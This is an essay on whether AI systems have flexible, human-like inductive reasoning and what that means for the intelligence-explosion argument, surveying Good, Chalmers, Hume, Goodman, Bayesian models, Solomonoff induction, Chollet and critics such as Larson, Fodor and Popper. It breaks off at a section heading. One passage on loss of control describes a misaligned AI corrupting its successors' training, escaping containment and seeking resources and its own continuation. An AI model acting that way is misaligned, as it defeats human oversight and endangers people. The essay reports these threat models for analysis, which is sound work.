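# Flexible inductive reasoning in AI systems and the argument for an intelligence explosion

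## The argument, and where inductive reasoning enters it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that years of progress take months or less. Philosophers, computer scientists and, more recently, senior staff at AI companies have argued that such a period could leave people unable to control the resulting systems. The argument assumes that AI systems can do scientific research, which depends at many points on inductive reasoning. To reason inductively is to draw a general or predictive conclusion that the observations support but do not guarantee. People constantly do this from very little evidence. For example, a visitor who finds three museums in a city closed on a Monday guesses that the fourth will be closed too, but drops the guess on seeing a queue at its door. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems can do the same across the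 range of problems that people handle.

The argument has five steps:

1. AI progress continues, and AI systems take on a growing range of intellectual work.
2. AI systems come to do AI research as well as people do.
3. Those systems build successors that are better at AI research than they are.
4. The successors build better successors in turn, and progress accelerates until years of it take months or less.
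5. People lose control of the resulting systems, with catastrophic consequences.

Step 2 is the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building AI, from writing code to choosing research questions. The loop in steps 3 and 4 is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Some writers use that term only for a loop with no people in it, as does the *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

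If good research requires inductive reasoning, then step 2 implicitly assumes that AI systems that match human researchers have this ability, or one that serves the same purpose. The induction premise is the claim that AI systems have, or soon will have, flexible human-like inductive reasoning.

### From Good to the 2026 paper

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but by 1998, according to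 his assistant, he suspected that it would drive humanity extinct.

Good's definition makes step 2 easy to establish, because a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity also beats them at inductive reasoning. The induction premise therefore holds by stipulation. The definition doesn't settle whether anyone could build such a machine, and on that question Good offered only the conjecture that the first one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

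In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke Good's paragraph down into premises. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything, such as a war or a deliberate ban, that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others.

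The argument gets from AI+ to AI++ by repeating one step. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between the first system that is more intelligent than its creators and those creators. If this system can create another that is at least δ more intelligent than itself, and each new system can do the same, enough repetitions lead to AI++. The argument assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. He also showed how this assumption might fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence produces only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the gains compound to about 21% and there is no explosion.

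Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers themselves run on the computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The whole infinite series would fit into four years, though in practice physical limits would prevent this. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, also separated gains in speed from gains in intelligence. The difference matters for induction because faster hardware lets a system test more hypotheses in a day but doesn't improve the hypotheses themselves.

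Many people doubt that "intelligence" names a single measurable thing, so Chalmers restated the argument without it. For any cognitive capacity G, G′(x) is the highest level of G that a system x can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying if people can create systems with more G than they have (G′(x) > G(x) when x is us), and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G from each system to its successor. Unless something prevents it, G then explodes, and so does any other capacity H that a large enough increase in G brings with it.

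Chalmers's example of G was programming ability. This version of the argument is the most useful for thinking about induction, because it raises the question of whether programming ability can amplify itself with little help from inductive reasoning, or whether any capacity that amplifies itself for long includes inductive reasoning. Chalmers did not address that question, and he described how far cognitive capacities go together as "a substantive open question".

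The most prominent recent statement of the argument is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 28 September 2026. It replaces intelligence with a narrower ability, that of doing AI research and development (R&D). Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), they wrote in a personal capacity. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress", with the effect of "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less".

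The paper describes a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at R&D, and this workforce then produces better AI systems. It concentrates on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas the company has to wait for factories to produce better chips.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from OpenAI's capacity to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by that figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much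 to run as present ones. It also assumes that each copy is an expert, which depends on the induction premise. If all the copies misread an experiment in the same way, they would be worth less than 20 million human researchers. Chan and colleagues also concede that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the loop: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs that take three months or more. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but think the loop could overcome all four. Sceptics such as the philosopher David Thorstad doubt that it could.

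Step 5 needs separate support because fast progress doesn't by itself imply lost control. Chan and colleagues argue that people who drop out of the research lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults in it. A system whose goals differ from its designers' intentions could then corrupt the training of its successors or escape its containment. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical literature by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, gives the usual explanation of why it might do so. Resources, influence and continued existence are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system with goals has a reason to seek them and may come into conflict with people over them. Critics reply that designers choose what they build, and that advanced AI may not need goals of its own. The review advises readers to treat such arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof.

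### Why research takes inductive reasoning

Deduction draws a conclusion that the premises guarantee. If the library closes at six on Tuesdays and today is Tuesday, it closes at six today. Induction goes beyond what the premises guarantee. If the bus has come late on each of the last ten mornings, it will probably come late tomorrow. Abduction proposes the hypothesis that would best explain an observation. If the kitchen floor is wet in front of the dishwasher, the dishwasher has probably leaked. A knocked-over bucket would leave the same puddle, so this conclusion could also be false, which is why abduction counts as inductive reasoning in the broad sense.

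In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe a cycle of work that AI systems would have to take over. It starts with formulating research questions and designing experiments, then moves to implementing, testing and refining new systems.

Suppose a team is training a model and its error rate jumps halfway through the run. The cause could be corrupt data, a faulty chip, or a setting that makes each learning step too large. Listing these candidates is abduction. The team then picks an experiment to distinguish them, such as restarting from a saved copy with smaller steps and the same data. If smaller steps fix the problem in a dozen small models, the team still has to decide whether the fix will work in a model a thousand times larger, which it can afford to train only once. Deduction helps with tasks such as working out what each hypothesis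 predicts, but it cannot settle whether the fix will work in the larger model.

Chan and colleagues touch on each of these activities without using the word "induction". Their evidence on abduction is unfavourable to current systems, because OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days. AI systems do better at judging ideas in advance, and in some situations they predict which research ideas will work more accurately than human experts do.

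In discussing computing power, Chan and colleagues consider extrapolation from small experiments, which they think more research could plausibly improve. A shortage of chips could stall the loop if researchers can learn what works in very large models only from very large experiments, but it matters less if small experiments are enough. So inductive skill affects how far progress accelerates in step 4, as well as whether step 2 happens at all.

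The current division of labour between people and AI systems supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26% of its R&D work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. But according to AISI, people across the industry still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. These are largely inductive judgements. People may still make them because AI systems make them badly, or only because companies are slow to hand them over, and we can't tell which from the division of labour alone.

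Good and Chalmers wrote about intelligence, and Chan and colleagues wrote about R&D ability. The induction premise is therefore a reconstruction of what their step 2 assumes, not a quotation from any of them.

### What "flexible" and "human-like" mean

A guest who faces an unfamiliar shower shows most of what "flexible" ought to cover. The guest has never seen this model, yet a few turns of the taps are enough to work it out. If the left tap runs cold, the guest gives up the idea that left means hot. And a sensible guest turns one tap at a time, because turning both would not show which does what. Four criteria capture this:

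- *Range*: the reasoner copes with new kinds of problem, and not only with variants of familiar ones.
- *Economy*: it needs few observations.
- *Revision*: it drops a hypothesis that is failing.
- *Choice of evidence*: it decides what to observe next.

"Human-like" means that the standard for each criterion is roughly what people achieve with the same problem and observations. The term describes performance and leaves open whether the system works internally as a brain does. Chalmers similarly chose to measure intelligence by behaviour alone, arguing that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside them.

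A system can do well on one criterion and badly on another, and a single score for "inductive reasoning" hides these differences. The choice of human comparison group also matters. Most adults can figure out how a shower works, but very few can do AI research, so a system could match ordinary adults on all four criteria and still fall short of step 2. Another system might match expert researchers within machine learning but have little range outside it.

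### Now, or soon

The induction premise combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI systems have the ability *now*. Experiments on current systems can test this, though the results go out of date with each new generation of models. The second is that AI systems will have the ability *soon*, which rests on trends and forecasts. A model's failure on a test today is evidence against the first claim but may be only weak evidence against the second. The second claim is enough for the argument, because step 2 concerns what AI systems come to do.

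The timescale meant by "soon" has also shortened. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries; he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives a chance of at least 60% that AI R&D with no human involvement happens by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI systems will be completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. Some evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. However, such predictions have a poor record, including Good's expectation of an ultraintelligent machine by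 2000.

The large surveys of researchers are now mostly of historical interest because respondents answered before the systems of 2026 existed. In a 2023 survey cited by Bales and colleagues, published AI researchers gave a 50% chance of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, about three quarters of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce human-level general intelligence. Lermen (2026) reports that Field and colleagues more recently interviewed 25 leading researchers from industry and academia, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as a serious risk. The sample is small, and the interviews measured concern more than expected timelines.

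## How inductive reasoning works in theory

The guest with the unfamiliar shower has to choose between several explanations that fit the same few observations. Theories of induction describe how a reasoner could make such choices well. Some include proofs of limits that apply to both people and machines.

### Hume's problem

The Scottish philosopher David Hume set out the basic difficulty with induction in 1739. Suppose all the bread a man has eaten has nourished him, and he expects the next loaf to do the same. He is assuming that cases he hasn't observed resemble those he has, which is known as the Uniformity Principle. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma about how to justify this principle. The man could try to prove it by pure reasoning, as in mathematics, but Hume thought that pure reasoning proves only what it would be contradictory to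 deny, and there is no contradiction in the next loaf poisoning him. Or he could argue that nature will stay uniform because it has been uniform so far, but then he would be assuming the principle he set out to support.

Hume thought that people make such inferences out of habit, and he did not expect them to stop. Someone who has always felt heat near a flame comes to expect heat from the next one. Kant replied that people could not have experience at all without the concept of causation, so they can know something about causes without induction. Other philosophers argue that inferring the best explanation is simply part of being rational, which would justify abduction first and ordinary induction through it. Many philosophers still think the problem has no solution.

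Hume's problem is no reason to think that AI systems must do worse than people at inductive reasoning. The induction premise is about how well a system reasons, not whether its inferences are justified. If Hume was right, people's inferences are no more justified than machines' are, yet people make good predictions all the time.

### Goodman's "grue"

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the Uniformity Principle wouldn't be enough even if someone could prove it. In a simplified version of his example, a thing is "grue" if it is green until the end of 2050 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits the rule "all emeralds are green" and the rule "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first rule predicts that emeralds will be green in 2051 and the second predicts that they will be blue. Assuming that nature is uniform doesn't settle which rule is right, because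 an emerald that stays grue is also uniform in terms of grueness.

The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make it more artificial than "green", because which word needs a date depends on which words a person starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue until the end of 2050 and green from then on. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue until the end of 2050 and bleen from then on", and would find "green" artificial. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in many more past predictions. Entrenchment describes which words people prefer to predict with, but it doesn't explain why that preference should lead to true predictions.

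Any finite set of observations fits many rules. The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number is double the last, but with 15 if the numbers are the most pieces you can cut a cake into with zero, one, two, three and then four straight cuts. A reasoner therefore needs a hypothesis space (the set of rules it can consider) and a prior (how plausible each rule is before any data).

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that every machine learning algorithm has built-in assumptions that make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others. Nobody can remove these assumptions, so the success of a person or an AI system depends on how well its assumptions suit the problems it will face.

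### Bayes' rule and the number game

Bayes' rule combines a prior with evidence. For a hypothesis h and observations X:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) ÷ P(X)

P(h) is the prior. P(X | h), the likelihood, is the probability of observing X if h is true. The result, P(h | X), is the probability of h after observing X. P(X) is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when we compare two of them, and the new odds are the old odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

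Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* applies this to a simple game. A hidden rule picks out some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few examples, drawn at random from the numbers that fit the rule, and judges which other numbers fit it.

Take two possible rules. "Even" covers 50 numbers, and "powers of two" covers six (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). Suppose a player starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of "even", because it is the more familiar idea. The first example is 16. If the rule is "even", the chance of drawing 16 is 1/50. If the rule is "powers of two", the chance is 1/6. So the new odds for "even" are:

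10 × (1/50) ÷ (1/6) = 10 × 6/50 = 1.2

One example has cut the odds from 10 to 1 down to 1.2 to 1. Each further power of two multiplies the odds for "powers of two" by another 50/6, or about 8.3. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the odds for "powers of two" are:

(50/6)⁴ ÷ 10 ≈ 4,823 ÷ 10 ≈ 482

| Examples so far | Odds | Chance that 10 fits the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 for "even" | 91% |
| 16 | 1.2 to 1 for "even" | 55% |
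| 16, 8 | 6.9 to 1 for "powers of two" | 13% |
| 16, 8, 2 | 58 to 1 for "powers of two" | 1.7% |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 482 to 1 for "powers of two" | 0.2% |

The smaller rule gains because the examples would be an unlikely coincidence under the larger one. If the rule were "even", four random draws from the even numbers would all be powers of two about once in 4,800 games. Tenenbaum calls this advantage of smaller rules the size principle. It depends on the examples being drawn from the numbers that fit the rule. If someone instead picked numbers from 1 to 100 at random and then announced whether each one fitted, a "yes" for 16 would be certain under both rules, so the odds would stay at 10 to 1.

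The last column shows how the player predicts. The player averages the predictions of all the rules, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the most likely rule. Only "even" includes 10, so the probability that 10 fits is the probability of "even".

Tenenbaum's full model had 5,083 hypotheses, nearly all of them intervals such as "between 15 and 24". He compared it with the judgments of eight people. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most other numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers such as 8 and 17. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, they accepted numbers close to the examples. The model reproduced all three patterns and accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. The figure fell to 74% without the size principle, and to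 47% for a version that always picked the smallest rule that fitted the examples.

Eight people is a small sample, and a larger dataset gives somewhat different results. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared the model with human judgments on 255 sets of examples, measuring the mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard model scored 0.36 and a version without the size principle scored 0.33, so the principle did not improve the fit. A version that used a single rule instead of averaging did much worse, at 0.60. The data include sets with a single example, and Tenenbaum had also found that the size principle wasn't needed to explain people's judgments in such cases. Averaging over hypotheses seems better supported than the size principle in his account.

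The prior is essential because likelihood alone can favor rules that are too narrow. "Powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers, so after the four examples its likelihood is about twice that of "powers of two". The likelihood of the set containing just 2, 8, 16 and 64 is about five times that of "powers of two". People ignore such rules because they find them implausible from the start, and Tenenbaum left them off his list of hypotheses.

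### Solomonoff induction

Tenenbaum had to decide which hypotheses to include. Ray Solomonoff, the AI researcher behind the idea of a speed explosion, looked for a prior that would cover every pattern a computer could produce. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based it on the length of computer programs. In the modern version, the data are a string of 0s and 1s, and each hypothesis is a program that prints such a string. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^−ℓ, which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for the prior probability of a string x:

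M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x followed by 1) ÷ M(x). If a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program both reproduce the data so far, the shorter one counts 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much. A program drops out when it predicts the wrong bit, just as the hypothesis "powers of two" would if the next example were 10.

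This method limits how much worse a weighted mixture of predictors can do than any one of its members. Suppose a predictor's loss is −log₂ p bits whenever it gave probability p to what then happened, so a 50% forecast adds one bit. The mixture gives any sequence at least as much probability as one member's probability times that member's weight. If the member's weight is 2⁻²⁰, the mixture's total loss can therefore never exceed that member's by more than 20 bits, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg connects this guarantee with an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that induction will work but hoped to show that it works whenever any method does.

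No computer can run the method, because computing M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually print x. Some programs run forever without printing it, and no general procedure can identify them all.

No algorithm can learn to predict every computable pattern, as an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows. Suppose some program P could. We can then construct a sequence of bits by running P at each step to get its probability that the next bit is 1. If that probability is at least 50%, the next bit is 0; otherwise it is 1. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is a computable pattern. Yet P never gives more than a 50% chance to the bit that comes next, so it never learns the pattern, which contradicts the assumption that P can learn them all.

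The argument applies to every AI system that runs on a computer, and to people too if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. No such reasoner has unlimited range, so the induction premise can require only a range comparable to people's.

Advocates reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff* (2009), Solomonoff maintained that the prior's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction", and computable methods can approximate the prior more and more closely. Sterkenburg objects that a forecaster must eventually stop approximating and make a prediction. If a computer program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it again.

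The method also depends on the choice of programming language. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists "grue" among the outstanding difficulties, because the grue hypothesis is the simpler one in a language where "grue" and "bleen" are basic terms. The standard defence is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the choice matters less as data accumulate. But that program can be arbitrarily long, so the defence helps little when a reasoner has only four examples, which is the situation the criterion of economy is meant to address. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) concludes that the theory does not provide a universal prior.

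Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend Solomonoff's theory partly by showing how it handles older puzzles. If a reasoner spreads belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens, the proportion "exactly 100%" has probability zero, and observing black ravens can never raise it. Solomonoff's prior avoids this problem because it gives every program some weight, including a program for "all ravens are black".

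Sterkenburg doubts the common view that the theory proves simpler hypotheses are better. The guarantee holds because every hypothesis in the mixture has some weight, and it would hold for many other ways of assigning the weights.

### Program induction

Program induction is a more practical relative of Solomonoff's method. The designer chooses a small programming language suited to the problem, and a search procedure looks for short programs in it that fit the data. Computer scientists call this "induction", but philosophers would call it abduction, as Case and Danger (2026) point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

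A language of this kind deals neatly with "powers of two except 32". Specifying one number out of 100 takes nearly seven bits, which divides the prior by about 100. The exception only doubles the likelihood, so the plain rule wins. Nobody has to list the hypotheses in advance either. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, used a grammar that builds logical rules out of simpler parts, and found good agreement with people's judgments in several well-known experiments. (This is Noah Goodman, not the philosopher of "grue".)

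The difficulty is searching through the possible programs, since there are about a million 20-bit programs and about a trillion 40-bit ones. Trying them all soon becomes impractical, so most current work aims to find good candidates sooner. The program-writing system DreamCoder learns which programs are plausible and trains a neural network to propose them. Case and Danger's system, AlexNot, varies programs and selects those that compress the data best, in a process modelled on evolution that uses no neural network. It keeps a range of candidate answers. A version of it has rediscovered known differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements.

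Candidate rules can also come from a language model. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), a language model proposes rules in ordinary English, and a Bayesian calculation then weighs them by prior and likelihood. English contains "green" but not "grue", so much of the prior in this approach comes from the people who shaped the language.

*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method in which a language model writes a new probabilistic program for each situation. Given a few results from a sports tournament, for example, the program might represent each player's hidden strength and how strength affects the chance of winning. Running the program produces a probability for each possible answer, and Zhang and colleagues train other language models to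 match these probabilities. The language model that writes the program contributes general knowledge about what matters in sport, while the program does the Bayesian arithmetic. If the model leaves out something important, such as an injury, the probabilities won't account for it, even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

These theories describe how to reason from evidence. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, asked how to measure whether a system does it well. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program may have no such ability. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency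 in acquiring new skills. In outline, a system's intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He defined the terms using the shortest program that solves the task. "Priors" is the fraction of that program's information that the system starts with. "Experience" is the relevant new information the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. "Generalisation difficulty" is the fraction of the solution still missing, given the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

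Suppose the shortest solution is 100 bits long, and two systems each start with 40 bits of it. The first reaches the required skill after receiving 20 more relevant bits, and the second after 40, so the denominators of their scores are 0.6 and 0.8. If the generalisation difficulty is the same for both, the first system scores a third higher. Knowledge irrelevant to the task barely lowers a system's score, so a model trained on most of the internet is at a disadvantage only where its training contained information relevant to the test.

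Chollet also disagreed with the simplest form of Occam's razor, the idea that the shortest program that fits the past is the best guide to the future. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both points. If −0.1 then turns out to be "true", the short rule fails, while a longer program that stores the old points and gives a new point the label of the nearest one is correct. This objection is weaker against Solomonoff induction, which keeps the longer program in its mixture with a lower weight.

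Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, since no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. As a practical test, Chollet proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require only knowledge he took to be innate in people, covering objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. The second objection matters less here, because the induction premise is about something close to efficient learning.

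### The four criteria and the invention of concepts

The theories cover the four criteria unevenly:

| Theory | Range | Economy | Revision | Choice of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian number game | Only the listed rules | Strong: a few examples are enough | Yes, within the list | No: the player receives the examples |
| Solomonoff induction | Every computable pattern, but only as an ideal | Limited total error, though the limit depends on the language | Yes | No: the data simply arrive |
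| Program induction | Whatever the language can express | Good if a short program fits | Yes, if the search finds an alternative | Not in the basic method |
| Chollet's measure | The chosen range of tasks | The main thing it measures | Only through its effect on learning | Possible, but with no separate score |

The gap in the last column is fairly easy to fill in principle. After seeing 16, a player who could ask about one number should ask about 10, because "even" includes it and "powers of two" does not. Asking about 32 would not distinguish the two rules, since both include it. Bayesian theory provides a way to calculate how much uncertainty each question should remove. Chollet's framework also allows for a learner whose actions affect what it observes next, and a learner that asks better questions would need less experience.

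The invention of new concepts is harder to fit into a Bayesian account, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses already under consideration. A doctor in 1800 who weighed "bad air" against "bad diet" as the cause of cholera could have applied the rule perfectly and never arrived at bacteria. If an observation contradicts every hypothesis on a fixed list, the reasoner has no alternative to adopt.

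Program induction can construct rules that nobody listed, but only from the parts its language provides. Solomonoff's theory includes every computable hypothesis from the start, so none has to be invented. It does this by assuming away the search for hypotheses, which a real scientist has to carry out.

The difference matters for automating AI research. Choosing the best learning rate, or the best combination of known training methods, means searching a space that someone has already described. Explaining why a new kind of model fails may require a concept that no one has thought of yet, and none of these theories gives a practical method for finding it.

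## Arguments that trained networks cannot reason this way, and the replies

Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training, in which developers show a neural network many examples and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its errors. Several critics argue that such a network can never come up with a truly new hypothesis. If they are right, the induction premise is false, and larger networks of the same kind won't make it true.

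### Larson: nobody has a theory of abduction

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Erik Larson, in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning generalises from past data.
2. Human-level intelligence also needs abduction, the ability to guess at explanations.
3. Nobody knows how to program abduction.
4. So machine learning as it stands does not lead to human-level intelligence.

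One of Larson's examples, which Tech Monitor quotes, is Copernicus. Astronomers had spent centuries fitting their data to a model with the Earth at the centre, so more data would not have led Copernicus to put the sun there. Researchers tried to program abduction using formal logic in the 1980s and 1990s, but in an interview for TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, Larson dismissed these attempts as a variant of deduction.

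A review published by the Independent Institute objects that Larson shows that computers don't think as people do, but not that they can't. It also criticizes him for using "abduction" as a catch-all for human intelligence. The third premise is also weak because a network can acquire an ability that nobody knows how to program. No one has ever written adequate rules for telling cats from dogs in photographs, yet trained networks do it well.

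The first premise is true, but the data include a lot of text in which people explain things. A network that learns to predict the next word of medical case notes will do better if it can work out the diagnosis before the doctor states it. Even Copernicus's idea was not entirely new, since Aristarchus of Samos had proposed a sun-centred system some 1,800 years earlier. Much of Copernicus's achievement was seeing that an unpopular hypothesis deserved to be worked out in detail.

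In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) accept that the training text is full of explanations but draw the opposite conclusion. If a driver asks a language model why a car won't start on a cold morning, the model might mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, and settle on the battery. Floridi and colleagues think the model is reproducing a common pattern from its training text. They compare it to a student who has seen many worked solutions and can solve a new problem only if it has the same format. They also think the model has no way to check its answer against an actual car.

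This last point applies to a model on its own, but AI companies usually run models inside a harness, the software that feeds a model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. If the harness lets a model run experiments, the model can check its guesses. Floridi and colleagues reply that needing such additions proves their point about the model. But a company that automates its research will use both, so step 2 of the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what the model and harness can do together.

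They also allow that if a model reaches the same hypothesis as a person by a different process, the difference may not matter for the content of the hypothesis. The induction premise concerns performance, so it could be true even if they are right about what happens inside the model.

### Fodor: anything may turn out to be relevant

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a difficulty about judging hypotheses, which arises even for a reasoner that has no trouble inventing them:

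1. Anything a person knows may bear on whether a hypothesis is true.
2. How good a hypothesis is depends on how well it fits with everything else the person believes.
3. A computation works step by step on small pieces of information, using only the features of those pieces.
4. So no computation of this kind can judge hypotheses as people do.

Suppose a gardener's tomatoes die. The explanation might come from a neighbour's remark about a new weedkiller or a half-remembered chemistry lesson, neither of which would appear in a list of facts about tomatoes. The weedkiller hypothesis also becomes more plausible if it explains why the beans next to the fence died while the roses by the house survived.

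Fodor connected this with the frame problem, which began as a technical difficulty in logic-based AI programs. A program that reasons about moving a cup needs a way to infer that the walls stay the same colour, and its designers did not want to list everything that each action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this technical version as more or less solved.

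In the harder version of the problem, a reasoner that checks every belief for relevance will never finish, but it seems unable to skip the irrelevant ones without already knowing which they are. Fodor calls this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" (quoted in Sperber and Wilson, 1996, *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*). In Sperber and Wilson's own theory, people favour information likely to yield many useful conclusions for little effort.

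People evidently handle the frame problem well enough with finite brains, so some physical process can do so. They also sometimes miss relevant facts. Many gardeners, for example, would never think of the weedkiller. Chow (2013) distinguishes six versions of the problem and notes that much of the controversy is about whether computation can solve it in a reasonable time. A reasoner can take shortcuts if it only has to do as well as people.

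Fodor's third premise also fits older AI programs better than it fits transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models. A transformer's attention mechanism lets it combine information from any part of its input according to content. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra tested this in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) by giving small networks 16 pairs of symbols and then asking for the partner of one symbol. A transformer was right every time. An LSTM, an older kind of network that compresses what it has read into a fixed-size summary, was right 0.5% of the time, no better than chance.

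The test is much easier than the gardener's problem, because the relevant pair contained the symbol in the question, whereas the neighbour's remark may not have mentioned tomatoes. Attention therefore removes one obstacle to using distant information, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will identify which information matters.

### Popper: conjecture and criticism

The philosopher Karl Popper denied that science uses induction at all. In his view, scientists guess at theories and try to refute them, and observations serve only to eliminate bad guesses. The physicist David Deutsch has applied this view to AI. He thinks that a computer could in principle do everything a human mind does, but not by extrapolating from data. The Popperian argument is:

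1. New explanations come from conjecture and criticism, never from observations.
2. Training fits a network to observations.
3. So training cannot produce a network that creates new explanations.

The conclusion does not follow, because the second premise describes how the network was trained, not what it does afterwards. A trained network can propose 20 hypotheses, and a program can test them and discard the ones that fail. This is conjecture and criticism, however the network learned to propose them. Popper also held that logic cannot explain where scientists get their ideas, so his account gives no reason to exclude a neural network as a source.

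A Popperian can answer that good criticism takes more than discarding failed guesses. A good scientist also looks for the test most likely to prove a favourite theory wrong, and reconsiders the whole problem when one guess after another fails. The first habit meets the criterion of choice of evidence and the second meets the criterion of revision. Experiments can measure how well AI systems meet both.

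Popper's views also affect the "soon" in the induction premise. In an interview with Tech Monitor, Larson cited Popper's argument that nobody can predict a radical new concept, just as nobody in the Stone Age could have said when the wheel would arrive. If human-like reasoning requires a conceptual breakthrough, this argument undermines confident forecasts that such reasoning is far away as much as forecasts that it will come by a particular year.

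### The 2023 essay on levels of reasoning

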